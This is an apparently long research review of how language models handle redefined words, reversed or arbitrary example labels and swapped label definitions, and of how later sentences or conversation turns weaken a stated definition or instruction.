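Average interference was positive in every model, ranging from 1.31 nats in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B to 2.71 in the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B. Losses of this size divide the odds by about 4 and 15, respectively. But interference varied a lot between items. It was positive in 95% of the measurements in OLMo-1B, but in only 61% in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. In the other 39%, the familiar word did not reduce the target's lead and usually increased it.

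Averaging the log-probabilities over an answer's tokens instead of adding them up makes little difference, so the result does not depend on how the calculation treats long answers. With this method, the averages for the 11 models ranged from 1.32 to 2.65 nats.

Wang used four wordings for each item. Interference averaged 3.15 nats when the prompt presented the definition as the rule of a game, 2.06 for a glossary, 1.94 for a definition that applied "for this passage only" and 1.75 for a technical document. The game prompt also has a different layout, with a labelled question and an instruction to answer in one word or phrase. Either could affect the result, so the higher interference may not be due to the game framing.

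The ranking of the wordings also varies from model to model. The instruction-tuned Mistral-7B had 5.00 nats of interference with the game rule and 0.87 with the glossary. The pretrained Gemma-2-9B had more interference with the glossary (3.01 nats) than with the game rule (1.68). Testing the wordings on a particular model is therefore a better way to choose one than relying on the averages.

### Stronger associations and larger losses

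If the interference comes from a word's learned associations, stronger associations should cause more of it. Stroop's experiments suggest something similar in people, who have more practice at reading words than at naming colours. Conflicting words greatly slowed colour naming, but when students read the words aloud instead, the conflicting ink colours added only 2.3 seconds per 100 words, too little to distinguish from chance.

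To measure how strong an association was, Wang gave each model a prompt without a redefinition, such as "a word related to doctor is", and subtracted the target's log-probability from the distractor's. For example, if "hospital" were 400 times as probable as "forest" after this prompt, the model's prior preference for "hospital" would be about six nats (the figures are invented). Across all items and models, these preferences spanned more than 20 nats.

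On average, interference rose by 0.086 nats for each additional nat of prior preference. Over a range of 20 nats, that adds up to about 1.7 nats, roughly the average interference of a typical model. But items with strong associations may also differ from other items in other ways, such as how common their words are. Wang therefore used a regression to estimate the effect of prior preference while holding constant word frequency, number of tokens, kind of redefinition, wording, model family, model size, instruction tuning, and whether the model already preferred the target without a definition. The estimate rose to 0.114 nats of interference per nat of prior preference, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.15.

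A stricter analysis that allowed for differences between individual items and models gave the same estimate but a much wider interval, from 0.01 to 0.21. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly certain, but its size remains uncertain.

Interference would grow by roughly one nat for each nat of prior preference if a model ignored the definition, and would not grow at all if the new meaning completely replaced the usual one. In these models it grows by 0.114 nats, which is much closer to full replacement. The definition removes most of the influence of a strong association and leaves perhaps a ninth of it. This estimate is rough because one short prompt measures an association imprecisely, which tends to make such estimates too low.

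The link also depends on the kind of redefinition. The estimate was 0.202 for arbitrary redefinitions, 0.185 for technical terms and 0.150 for double meanings and names, all clearly above zero. For antonyms it was 0.026, which could easily be chance. If "small" supports both "big" and its own synonyms, a preference between two such words may be a poor measure of how strongly the usual meaning competes. The different question used for antonyms could also explain the low estimate.

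In people, a stronger association sometimes interferes less. Stroop cites a 1921 study by Kline, in which people learned new partners for pairs such as states and their capitals. Interference was greatest when people could recall the old pair 45% to 70% of the time, and weaker when they knew it better. In the models, by contrast, average interference rose steadily across ten groups of measurements, which Wang sorted from weakest to strongest prior preference.

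Wang measured the strength of the associations but did not change it, so these results don't prove that the associations cause the interference. A factor missing from the regression could make certain words both strongly associated and hard to redefine. A more direct test would train a model to strengthen one of a word's associations and then check whether the word became harder to redefine.

### Evidence from facts in larger models

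*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found a similar pattern in much larger models, but only under certain conditions. The study put a false sentence about a fact, such as who directed a film, before a question on the same fact. The 450 questions ranged from obscure subjects to famous ones, with Wikipedia page views as a rough guide to how often the fact appeared in a model's training data.

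When the false sentence stood alone before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it at least 97% of the time. The subject's fame made little difference in four of the five models tested, but Llama 4 Maverick followed the sentence for 94.7% of the obscure subjects and only 72.0% of the famous ones.

The results changed when the models answered the question from memory before receiving the false sentence. Claude then followed the sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. All five models kept their own answer more often when the subject was well known. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence in 84.6% of its answers about obscure subjects, but in only 53.8% of those about famous ones.

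A glossary prompt is more like the single false sentence than the conversation, because the model has not yet given an answer based on the usual meaning. With the single false sentence, the strength of the prior hardly affected most models' answers. This doesn't contradict Wang, since a strong association can reduce the correct answer's lead without changing which answer the model gives. But it suggests that a smaller lead may matter once something else in the prompt, such as the model's own earlier answer, favours the usual meaning.

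The comparison is limited because a model has good reason to reject a false claim but not a definition. The wording of the task also mattered a great deal. The models in Jeripity Venkata's study followed the document almost every time when told to answer only from it. They still followed it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge instead. Wang's prompts all indicate in some way that the definition applies, so they leave less doubt about which source the model should follow.

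### Model size and instruction tuning

In Wang's regression, instruction-tuned models had 0.74 nats less interference than pretrained ones, other things being equal. Larger models also had less interference. If the regression uses the natural logarithm of model size, going from 1 billion to 9 billion weights would reduce interference by about 0.7 nats.

The averages for individual models show a less consistent pattern. The next table shows the five models tested both before and after instruction tuning. Its last two columns combine Wang's averages for the three kinds of redefinition other than antonyms, weighted by the number of items.

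| Model | All items, pretrained | All items, tuned | Without antonyms, pretrained | Without antonyms, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.31 | 2.58 | 3.02 | 3.32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.67 | 2.56 | 2.05 | 4.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.71 | 1.72 | 3.09 | 2.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.67 | 2.26 | 3.35 | 3.86 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.33 | 1.31 | 3.06 | 2.92 |

Across all items, interference was higher after instruction tuning in the two smallest models and lower in the three larger ones. When the antonyms are excluded, it was higher after tuning in three of the five models and only slightly lower in the other two. Much of the apparent benefit of tuning therefore comes from the antonyms, the only group of items that used a different question. If that question encourages tuned models to produce opposites, the benefit may have little to do with following definitions.

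These averages are compatible with the regression, which compares models at the same strength of prior preference. A tuned model could handle an equally strong association better than an untuned one and still show as much interference overall, because its preferences are stronger. The averages are more relevant to whether tuning makes a model safer to use with a glossary, but they are inconclusive.

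Results for model size were similarly split. Before tuning, the larger model in both the Qwen and Gemma families had more interference than the smaller one, although the difference was negligible for Qwen without the antonyms. After tuning, the larger model had less, with or without the antonyms. Two families are a weak basis for predictions about models hundreds of times larger, and tests with redefined constants and code have produced conflicting evidence on size.

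### From a smaller lead to a wrong answer

Whether a model gets the answer wrong depends on both the interference and the target's lead with a neutral word. "Doctor" reduced the lead of "forest" by 8.61 nats, but 8.03 nats remained. If another target led by three nats with a neutral word and lost four to interference, the distractor would win, even though the loss was less than half as large. Average interference therefore cannot show how often distractors won.

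Wang argues that developers could use prior preference to find the words most at risk before they deploy a glossary, since measuring it takes only one run of the model. This makes sense as a rough guide to where trouble is likely, but it isn't much help for a single word. Even a prior preference ten nats stronger would add only about 1.1 nats of expected interference, or 2.0 for an arbitrary redefinition. Running the model on the actual definition takes about as much computation and gives S directly.

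The experiment also leaves out much of ordinary use. The prompts were in English and only a few lines long, with the question right after the definition. Wang calculated only the probabilities of two fixed answers and did not have the models write their own. In free text, a model might write "tree", explain the glossary before answering, or use "doctor" in its usual sense several sentences later. A shift in probability between "forest" and "hospital" does not predict which of these it will do.

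For the best current models, only the answers are well documented. GPT-6-astra scored 99.8% in Wu and Xiao's test, which could happen with no interference from the usual meaning or with interference that took several nats off a very large lead for the correct answer. Finding out which would require the probabilities of words that the model almost never writes, and developers of closed models often do not release those.

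## New meanings taught by examples: reversed and arbitrary labels

Wang's glossary prompts state the new meaning of "doctor". A prompt can also leave the model to infer a new meaning from examples. Researchers have mostly studied this with classification tasks, in which a model assigns each text one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for film reviews. They reverse the labels in the examples and see whether the model does the same with a new text. An invented prompt of this kind could contain the following:

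| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| "A warm, funny film" | negative |
| "Two wasted hours" | positive |
| "I loved every minute" | (the model fills this in) |

By the usual meaning, the last review is positive. The examples give praise the label "negative", so a model that has picked up the reversal will write "negative". Most studies score the answers against the true labels, but some score them against the reversed ones. A model that is otherwise perfect at judging reviews would get these scores:

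| What the model does | Score against true labels | Score against reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reversal | 100% | 0% |
| Drops its prior and guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Follows the examples | 0% | 100% |

A score of 50% is ambiguous, because a model that follows the reversal on half the reviews gets the same result as one that guesses. Models also make ordinary mistakes, so one that gets 80% with normal labels would fall to 20%, not zero, if it reversed every answer.

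A companion test replaces the labels with unrelated words, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. The model still has to learn from the examples which label goes with which kind of review, but the labels have no usual meaning that conflicts with the examples. If a model succeeds with "foo" and "bar" but fails with reversed labels, it can learn from examples, so the usual meaning of the labels must cause the failure.

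### Larger models were the first to reverse

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) ran both tests in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, using models from 2020 to 2022. The OpenAI models were GPT-3, in four sizes up to about 175 billion weights, and the later InstructGPT and Codex. The Google models were PaLM, with 8, 62 or 540 billion weights, and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. The tasks included judging film reviews, spotting hate speech and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Each prompt normally had 16 examples per label. They reversed a growing share of the labels, from none to all, and scored the models' answers to 100 test items per task against the true labels.

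With normal labels, the InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3%. When every label in the examples was reversed, it scored 22.5%, still marked against the normal labels. It would have scored about 10% if it had reversed every answer, so it followed the examples on most items but not all. PaLM's lowest score was 31%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and even the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about chance, not clearly below it.

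The researchers conclude that the ability to override a prior emerges as models get larger. This is a little surprising, since larger models presumably have stronger associations to override. It is also the opposite of the inverse scaling (worse results in larger models) reported for some redefined constants. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the largest GPT-3 model was very large and still did not reverse its answers. On two of the tasks it was guessing even with normal labels, so it had little to reverse. OpenAI also hadn't published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so the researchers had to assume their order by size.

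The results also depended on the task. When models had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, accuracy fell in every model, including the small ones, as the share of reversed labels grew. The researchers don't know why. Perhaps models associate "subjective" with subjective sentences less strongly than they associate "positive" with praise, which would fit Wang's finding that stronger associations interfere more.

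*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test with 16 examples per prompt and found the same effect of size, both in chat models and in models without instruction tuning. It describes this behaviour as larger models being more easily affected by noise. Following the labels is the best policy when all of them are reversed, but a model that does this readily may also learn from errors it should ignore, such as when a quarter of the labels are wrong.

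### Arbitrary labels were easier than reversed ones

In the companion test, large models lost little accuracy when "foo" and "bar" replaced the normal labels, while small models lost a lot. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues then compared the two tests, counting an answer as right if it followed the examples. Models were almost always more accurate with "foo" and "bar" than with reversed labels. The gap was widest in medium-sized models and reached 74 points for text-curie-001 on film reviews. That model could learn two new labels from 32 examples, but it failed when the examples swapped "positive" and "negative". This is about as clear a demonstration of interference from usual meanings as the older literature offers.

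Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found the same order in models with 40 to 70 billion weights. Normal labels took the fewest examples to learn, arbitrary labels took more, and reversed labels took the most.

Arbitrary labels can be words that already have a meaning. Code-davinci-002, the strongest Codex model, did about as well with digits, letters or the names of fruit as with "foo" and "bar". "Apple" has a strong usual meaning, but that meaning has no bearing on whether a review is favourable. In the pronoun puzzles of Eisenschlos and colleagues, however, existing words with unrelated new meanings were somewhat harder than invented ones. The difference may come from the number of examples, or it may arise because a label stands alone after each text, while the redefined word in a puzzle is part of a sentence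 that the model has to interpret.

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues also tried changing the words inside the texts. They mapped a share of the words in each prompt to other words from the same prompt and kept "foo" and "bar" as labels. Small models were guessing once 25% to 50% of the words had changed, and large models mostly were by 75% to 100%. The task is nearly hopeless at the upper end, because the model would have to decode a whole vocabulary from a few dozen labelled texts. Examples are a practical way to redefine two labels, since a label appears in every example, but they work poorly for many words that each occur once or twice.

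### Instruction tuning and symbol tuning

Flan-PaLM did not score below chance at any size, even when every label in the prompt was reversed. But when the labels were "foo" and "bar", it did better than PaLM, by 9.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter version. Instruction tuning had made the models better at learning from examples, but it had increased their reliance on the labels' usual meanings even more.

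Instruction tuning may not always have this effect. Text-davinci-002 readily reversed its answers, even though it belongs to a family that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues left that family out of their comparison because they couldn't tell what else separated it from GPT-3. The effect may come more narrowly from Flan-PaLM's training tasks, which used ordinary labels in their ordinary sense. A model could often solve these tasks from the instruction and the labels alone, so training did little to make it learn the labels' meanings from the examples.

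Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, tested a remedy based on this idea. They trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 classification datasets, with the instructions removed and the labels replaced by arbitrary ones from a list of about 30,000 numbers, letter combinations and words, so the model could work out the task only from the examples in the prompt. They did not deliberately reverse labels in any of the training prompts.

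The researchers then gave the models six new tasks with reversed labels and four examples per label. They scored the answers against the reversed labels, so here a high percentage means the model followed the examples. To check that extra training alone could not explain the results, they also continued the original instruction tuning for the same number of steps.

| Model | Before | After more instruction tuning | After symbol tuning |
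|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | 26.5% | 26.3% | 53.0% |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | 23.8% | 24.2% | 57.5% |
| Flan-PaLM-62B, longer pretraining | 27.3% | 26.5% | 62.3% |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 20.7% | 19.2% | 54.7% |

Symbol tuning raised the scores by 26 to 35 points, while more instruction tuning barely changed them. The models' tendency to keep the usual labels therefore depends heavily on training and isn't a fixed limit of the network. Symbol tuning removed much of this tendency in only 1,000 to 4,000 training steps, compared with 21,000 to 60,000 for the original instruction tuning. But it didn't make the models reliable at reversing labels. They followed the reversal well on some tasks and not on others, and their average score was only a little above chance.

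The kind of label used in training also made a difference. Flan-PaLM-8B reached 33.3% on reversed labels when its training labels were only numbers, and 34.3% when they were only letter combinations. Training only on words gave the best results at every model size tested. Numbers and letter combinations have little usual meaning, so training on them may teach a model to read the examples but not to disregard what a label normally means.

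This lowered the accuracy of the smallest model, Flan-PaLM-8B, from 63.9% to 57.6% on prompts with normal labels and an instruction, while the larger models gained one or two points. The researchers suspect that the small model had started to treat every label as arbitrary, including the ones that would have helped it.

Instruction tuning looks more useful when the prompt states the new meaning. It helped models use one-line descriptions in Patel and colleagues' database questions, and it was associated with slightly less interference in Wang's regression. These results are compatible with those from reversed examples if instruction tuning mainly teaches a model to act on what a prompt states about the task. Such a model would tend to follow a stated definition of "overpaid" but not reversed examples that contradict a heading giving the task as "sentiment".

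### Small models and the "Semantic Anchors" study

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. The eight datasets covered film reviews, hate speech, paraphrases, news topics and whether one sentence follows from another. Prompts had one, two, four or eight examples, with either correct or reversed labels. (Where there were three or four labels, each moved one place along.)

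The study compares each answer with the true label, the answer the same model gave without examples (agreement with the prior), and the label the examples call for (agreement with the prompt). Given eight correctly labelled film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 92.5% of the time and repeated the answer it had given without examples 89.8% of the time. Krishna Kumar concludes that examples refine a model's prior rather than replace it.

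The results for one set of question pairs don't fit this well. Without examples, the same model judged only 40.6% of the pairs correctly. Eight correct examples raised this to 78.4%, and the model repeated its earlier answer on just 34.9% of the pairs. Eight reversed examples also raised accuracy, to 71.6%. They apparently helped the model with the task without changing what it took the labels to mean. A model's answers without examples are therefore not always a good guide to the usual meaning of a label.

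The study's best-known number, a "semantic override rate" of exactly 0% for every model and task, is worthless as evidence. An answer counts toward the rate only if it matches both the true label and the reversed label, and the two always differ, so even a model that followed every reversal would get 0%.

The accuracies in the appendix are more informative. These are the scores against the true labels on SST-2:

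| Model | 8 correct examples | 1 reversed example | 8 reversed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 91.9% | 78.5% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 76.1% | 55.8% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 91.8% | 87.3% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 92.3% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2% | 84.0% | 66.9% |
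| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 87.0% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1% | 90.1% | 63.0% |

The pretrained Llama followed the reversal on almost two thirds of the reviews. Mistral did about as well on a second set of film reviews, where its accuracy on the original labels fell to 37.0%, and four of the eight models fell below 50% on hate speech. In every model, accuracy on SST-2 was still falling between four and eight examples, so more examples would probably lower it further. The paper's subtitle, "Why Small LLMs Cannot Flip Their Labels", is too strong for these results, which show that the models cannot flip their labels reliably after eight examples.

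With eight reversed examples, the pretrained Llama model scored lower than the instruction-tuned version on six of the eight datasets, which means it used the usual labels less often. On hate speech the gap was 19 points. This agrees with the results for PaLM and Flan-PaLM, although it is a single pair of models and some of the other gaps are tiny.

Every prompt in this study also began with an instruction, such as to classify the review "as POS or NEG", and did not mention that the labels were swapped. A model that keeps the usual meaning is following the instruction. It is hard to call that an error after one reversed example, which could easily be a typing mistake.

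*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports better results for small models. All the models it tested, some with only 1.2 or 1.3 billion weights, learned reversed labels from examples on tasks that depend on understanding a text. They included state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at each earlier token. Together with the Llama results, this makes it doubtful that a model needs a minimum size to learn reversed labels, at least for newer models.

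### Dozens or hundreds of examples

If a model weighs examples as evidence, a strong prior should delay the reversal but not prevent it. Suppose the prior favours the usual labels by six nats and each reversed example adds 0.2 nats in favour of the new ones (both figures are invented). The usual and new labels are then equally likely after 30 examples, and further examples make the new ones more likely.

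Kossen and colleagues found that models given examples with reversed labels did significantly better than chance, but their accuracy levelled off well below what they achieved with normal labels, even when the examples filled the longest prompt the models could take. They concluded that label relationships learned in pretraining have "a permanent effect" that examples cannot overcome. The models were from 2023 and could process only prompts that are short by current standards.

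A later paper, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), reports contrary evidence from rotating the three labels in a set of financial news sentences. The model learned to use the rotated labels, but it needed far more examples than it did to adopt a personality trait in the study's main experiments, which used up to 128. A formula that adds prior and evidence, much like the invented calculation above, predicted the model's probabilities with a correlation of 0.96 on held-out data. The formula also covered artificial changes to the model's internal values, so the correlation doesn't test the effect of the examples alone.

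Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) had much less success with a different task in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*. Gemma-2-27B had to decide whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. The researchers had about 150 examples. With examples in the prompt alone, the model "struggles severely". Fine-tuning the model's weights on the examples worked much better.

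The difficulty of the task may explain part of the disagreement. A wrong label on a glowing review is obvious. In the route task, the model has to trace the route correctly before it can tell that a "yes" is wrong, and if it often makes mistakes in tracing, a reversed label looks much like one of its own errors. Bornschein and colleagues also tested a prompt warning that began "All answers are flipped! Yes is No and No is Yes!" The warning clearly improved the fine-tuned models, but the researchers did not report its effect on a model with unchanged weights, which would have been a more direct comparison between stating a reversal and showing it.

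Nobody seems to have published tests of reversed labels on the reasoning models of 2026. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer, so they could note that the labels are reversed and then apply that as a rule. The examples would then work much like a stated definition, which the best current models follow almost every time in Wu and Xiao's test of redefined constants. Krishna Kumar's models could not do this because they could write at most three tokens.

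### Swapping the stated definitions

Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, kept the labels but attached the wrong definitions to them. In their main task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first ("entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). The researchers tested GPT-4, Llama-3-8B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B on all six ways of matching the three definitions to the three labels, only one of which is correct.

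In the example they print, the right answer is "neutral", and Llama-3 chose whichever label had the definition of "neutral" in all six orderings. It had fully accepted the swap. The averages show that this was unusual. The study scores answers by the labels' usual meaning, with a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for chance:

| Model | Correct definitions | Average of the five wrong orderings |
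|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.48 |

A model that made no mistakes and adopted every swapped definition would average about −0.2 over the wrong orderings, because the three that exchange two labels would give 0 and the two that move all three would give −0.5. GPT-4's average was far higher, at 0.74. Even if the whole drop came from items where it accepted the swap, it accepted the swap on only about a tenth of the items. Mohammadi and colleagues write that models "generally prioritize the explicit definitions" over what they have learned, but their results on this task support the opposite. They report only the average over the wrong orderings, so we can't tell whether models accept an exchange of "neutral" and "entailment", for example, more easily than one of "entailment" and "contradiction".

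Swapping had more effect on specialised labels. When the task was to sort posts about mental health by aspects of well-being, such as "social" or "physical", GPT-4's score fell from 0.35 to 0.17 and Phi-3-mini's from 0.32 to 0.11. These labels are vaguer, so the models may have relied more on the definitions. But scores would also fall if the models picked labels at random, so the drop doesn't show that they followed the wrong definitions.

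A separate experiment used plainly false definitions, such as one that defined a "contradiction" as a sentence that must be true if the first one is. GPT-4 declined to answer. That is defensible, because the prompt asked the model to read the definitions but did not present them as specific to the task, and a reader who knows the settled meaning of "contradiction" could take the definition for a mistake. The swapped orderings could also be read as mistakes, so the low rate of acceptance may reflect the wording of the prompt as much as the models' ability to use a new definition.

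### Other explanations for a reversed answer

A model that writes "negative" after praise may have learned a new meaning for the word. It may also be judging the review as usual and then outputting the opposite label, without changing what either word means. Both explanations fit the same examples and would lead to the same score. A researcher could try to distinguish them by using the label in a different task in the same prompt, such as asking for a "negative" review and checking whether the model writes praise.

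A handful of examples can also fit other explanations. The person who labelled the reviews may have been careless, or the labels may record the opinion of somebody who disagrees with the reviewer. More examples make carelessness less likely, but they can't rule out every rule that would produce the same labels.

A label is also a word that the model has to output, and models tend to reuse words that have already filled that position. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) demonstrated this with pretrained models of 0.8 to 8 billion weights. The models read eight short descriptions of animals, each followed by a label, and then had to label a ninth. When all eight labels were "cat", the models ranked "cat" above "dog" for at least 88% of the descriptions of dogs. This result is not evidence that the models had learned to use "cat" to mean "dog".

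Liu then used five nonsense words as labels, assigned at random, so there was no meaning to learn. The models still put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Producing "foo" or "bar" is therefore weak evidence of learning, and to show learning the model must choose the right one of the two. The test by Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues meets this standard because each label occurs equally often in the prompt, so a model that merely reused the labels would score about 50%.

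Reuse can still distort tests with few examples. With a single example, a model sees only one of the two labels. Order also matters. In Liu's experiment, placing one correctly labelled dog at the end of the list raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but placing the same example at the beginning had no effect.

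## How later sentences and distance weaken a definition

The order of a prompt matters for definitions as well as for examples. Later text can weaken an explicit definition, even without mentioning it.

### One sentence after a definition

Goworek and Dubossarsky tested this with 30 common words: ten nouns, ten verbs and ten adjectives. They paired each word with every other word in both directions, which gives 30 × 29 = 870 ordered pairs. The order matters because defining "letter" as "mouse" is not the same as defining "mouse" as "letter". A full prompt had three parts:

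1. A definition, for instance that the word "letter" should be interpreted as if it were the word "mouse".
2. A sentence containing one of the two words, with nothing to connect it to the definition.
3. An unfinished sentence, such as "The cat chased the tiny gray".

The researchers recorded the probability of each of the two words being the next word, and averaged the results over ten different sentences for each condition. They also ran prompts without the definition, without the sentence, or without either. They tested only one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

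If a prompt defines "letter" as "mouse", the cat should be chasing a letter. When the prompt gave only the definition, the model preferred the word that fit it, by 59% to 2% on average, so the model does not generally fail to apply new meanings.

The model showed no sign of guessing from the sentence "The letter eats crumbs" alone that "letter" stands for "mouse", as a person might. The sentence raised the probability of "mouse" as the thing the cat was chasing by only five percentage points, and hardly changed the probability of "letter".

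The definition and the sentence together had effects that neither had alone. Goworek and Dubossarsky distinguish four relations between the two. In the table, the instructed word is the one the definition calls for. The model completes the sentence about the cat when "letter" means "mouse", and "She put a stamp on the envelope and mailed the" when "mouse" means "letter". The last two columns show how many percentage points the sentence added or took away in a smaller repeat with 56 pairs of nouns, where the definition applied "for the rest of this conversation".

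| Relation | Definition | Sentence after it | Effect over 870 pairs | Instructed word | Ordinary word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | "letter" means "mouse" | "The letter eats crumbs" | Almost none | +15 | 0 |
| Contradicting | "mouse" means "letter" | "The letter eats crumbs" | Preference reversed | −36 | +50 |
| Competing | "letter" means "mouse" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Preference reversed | −28 | +34 |
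| Compatible | "mouse" means "letter" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Instructed word weaker but still ahead | +5 | +2 |

The contradicting sentence uses "letter" for a mouse, the opposite of what the definition calls for, so it is not very surprising that it weakened the definition's effect on the model. The competing sentence is more troubling because it is an ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs, and the model still goes back to writing "mouse" after it.

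The reversals held when the researchers tried four other wordings of the definition. With each one, the competing sentence made the ordinary word more probable, by 12 to 34 points. The effect of a compatible sentence was less consistent. Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that an ordinary use of "mouse" dilutes its new meaning, but with the other wordings the instructed word's probability changed by between −8 and +5 points.

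Returning to the ordinary word may not be a mistake. The definition gives "letter" the meaning of "mouse" without taking that meaning away from "mouse", so a cat can still chase a mouse. The definition also covers how to interpret a word, while the test measures which word the model writes. One of the other wordings told the model to change only how it interpreted the words, not how it produced them. With that wording, the contradicting sentence still lowered the instructed word's probability by 33 percentage points, so the probability must have been at least 33% beforehand, even though the model had been told not to use the new meaning in its own writing.

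### Priming

Goworek and Dubossarsky use the term priming for the boost that a word gets merely from appearing earlier in the prompt. A definition of "letter" as "mouse" contains both words, so it could boost both. To remove this effect, they compared each prompt with one that had the same definition and the same unfinished sentence but nothing in between:

Effect of the sentence = probability with the sentence − probability without it

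Priming by the definition is the same in both prompts, so it cancels out in the subtraction. But the sentence mentions one of the words again, and priming from that mention remains. This remaining priming is probably small, because the sentence moved the probabilities by only a few points in the prompts without a definition.

However, a small change in percentage points can be a large change in odds. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, one mention could make an improbable word 10 to 100 times more probable. A thirtyfold boost raises a word's probability from 0.001% to only 0.03%. But after a definition, the instructed word has a probability of 59% and the ordinary word 2%, a ratio of about 30 to 1, so a thirtyfold boost to the ordinary word's odds would make the two about equally likely. The real boost is probably smaller, because the definition has already mentioned both words once.

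The results of the smaller repeat fit this explanation fairly well. In all four rows of the table, the word that gained was the one in the sentence, and it gained in both of the unfinished sentences the model had to complete. After a definition of "mouse" as "letter" and the sentence "The letter eats crumbs", "letter" rose by about 50 points both as the thing mailed and as the thing the cat chased. A model that had gone back to normal English would not have the cat chase a letter. The model may have adopted the opposite definition, as Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest, or favoured the word it had processed most recently.

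Priming cannot explain why "mouse" became less probable in the compatible condition of the main experiment, even though the sentence repeats the word. The researchers leave open how much of their result is due to priming. Inserting a sentence that mentions a word without using it in either sense, such as "The next page contains the word 'letter'", could help measure this.

### Sentences that suit one of the meanings

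A single mid-sized model from 2024 is a narrow basis for conclusions about language models. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on a related question. They gave 150 familiar Mandarin nouns new English meanings, for instance by defining the word for "programmer" as "apple", and asked the models to translate sentences containing those nouns. A sentence's topic could favor the usual meaning, as employment does for "programmer", or the new one, as ripeness does for "apple".

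The models used the new meaning in 64.3% of translations when the sentence suited the usual meaning and in 85.9% when it suited the new one. In a separate experiment, both meanings fitted the sentence, as when the name of one fruit stands for another, and the models used the new meaning in 79.6% of translations. So models often adopt a definition even when the sentence would make sense without it.

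Part of the gap between 64.3% and 85.9% has little to do with definitions. Even without a definition, the models gave the noun's usual translation in 85.6% of the sentences that suited it and in only 71.0% of those that did not. The models also differed widely from one another. DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a small older model, used the new meaning 24.7% of the time, while Gemma-3-27B used it 98.0% of the time.

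A fifth of the prompts told the model to ignore the definition, so a high rate of using the new meaning doesn't always show that the model followed instructions. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 used the new meaning in 29% of those prompts and in about 98% of the others, so the surrounding sentence can have changed very few of its translations when the definition was supposed to apply. With reasoning on, it followed both kinds of instruction almost perfectly. Reasoning instead led two Qwen3 models to use the new meaning nearly every time, even when the prompt told them not to.

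### Wording, repetition and placement

When a definition is tentative, the surrounding sentence has more influence on which meaning a model uses. When Wu and colleagues replaced "means" with "may mean", use of the new meaning fell from 64.3% to 39.4% in sentences that suited the usual meaning, but only from 85.9% to 75.3% in those that suited the new one. This is sensible, since a reader told that a word "may mean" something has reason to check whether that meaning fits.

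How the prompt introduced the definition mattered too. The new meaning appeared in 82.0% of translations when the prompt gave a bare dictionary entry, 77.5% when it gave a rule for a newly documented variety of Mandarin, and 71.7% when it gave a rule in a language game. Wang, using a different measure and different models, also found the most interference when the definition was presented as a game rule, so this may be a poor way to present one.

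The prompts normally placed the definition between the task and the Mandarin sentence. Putting five copies there instead of one slightly reduced use of the new meaning, from 75.1% to 71.7%. Adding a single copy after the sentence raised the figure to 84.2%, and using one copy before the task and one after the sentence raised it to 86.6%. Placing the definition near the end also helped in Patel and colleagues' database questions. A reminder of the definition just before the answer probably helps more than several at the top of the prompt.

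### Many turns that go against an instruction

In a conversation, a model's earlier answers become part of the prompt, so one lapse can make the next more likely. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, measured this with instructions about what to write, such as answering every question with "USA". After the instruction, they added 1 to 50 turns in which the assistant appeared to have answered "EU", then asked a new question.

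After three such turns, only six of the 13 models still followed instructions of this kind more than half the time. Averaged over all conversation lengths, Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction 99% of the time, while Qwen3 235B did so 1% of the time. Models followed the instruction more often when the earlier answers were full responses that varied from turn to turn, such as translations into the wrong language (43% on average), than when they were fixed answers (27%).

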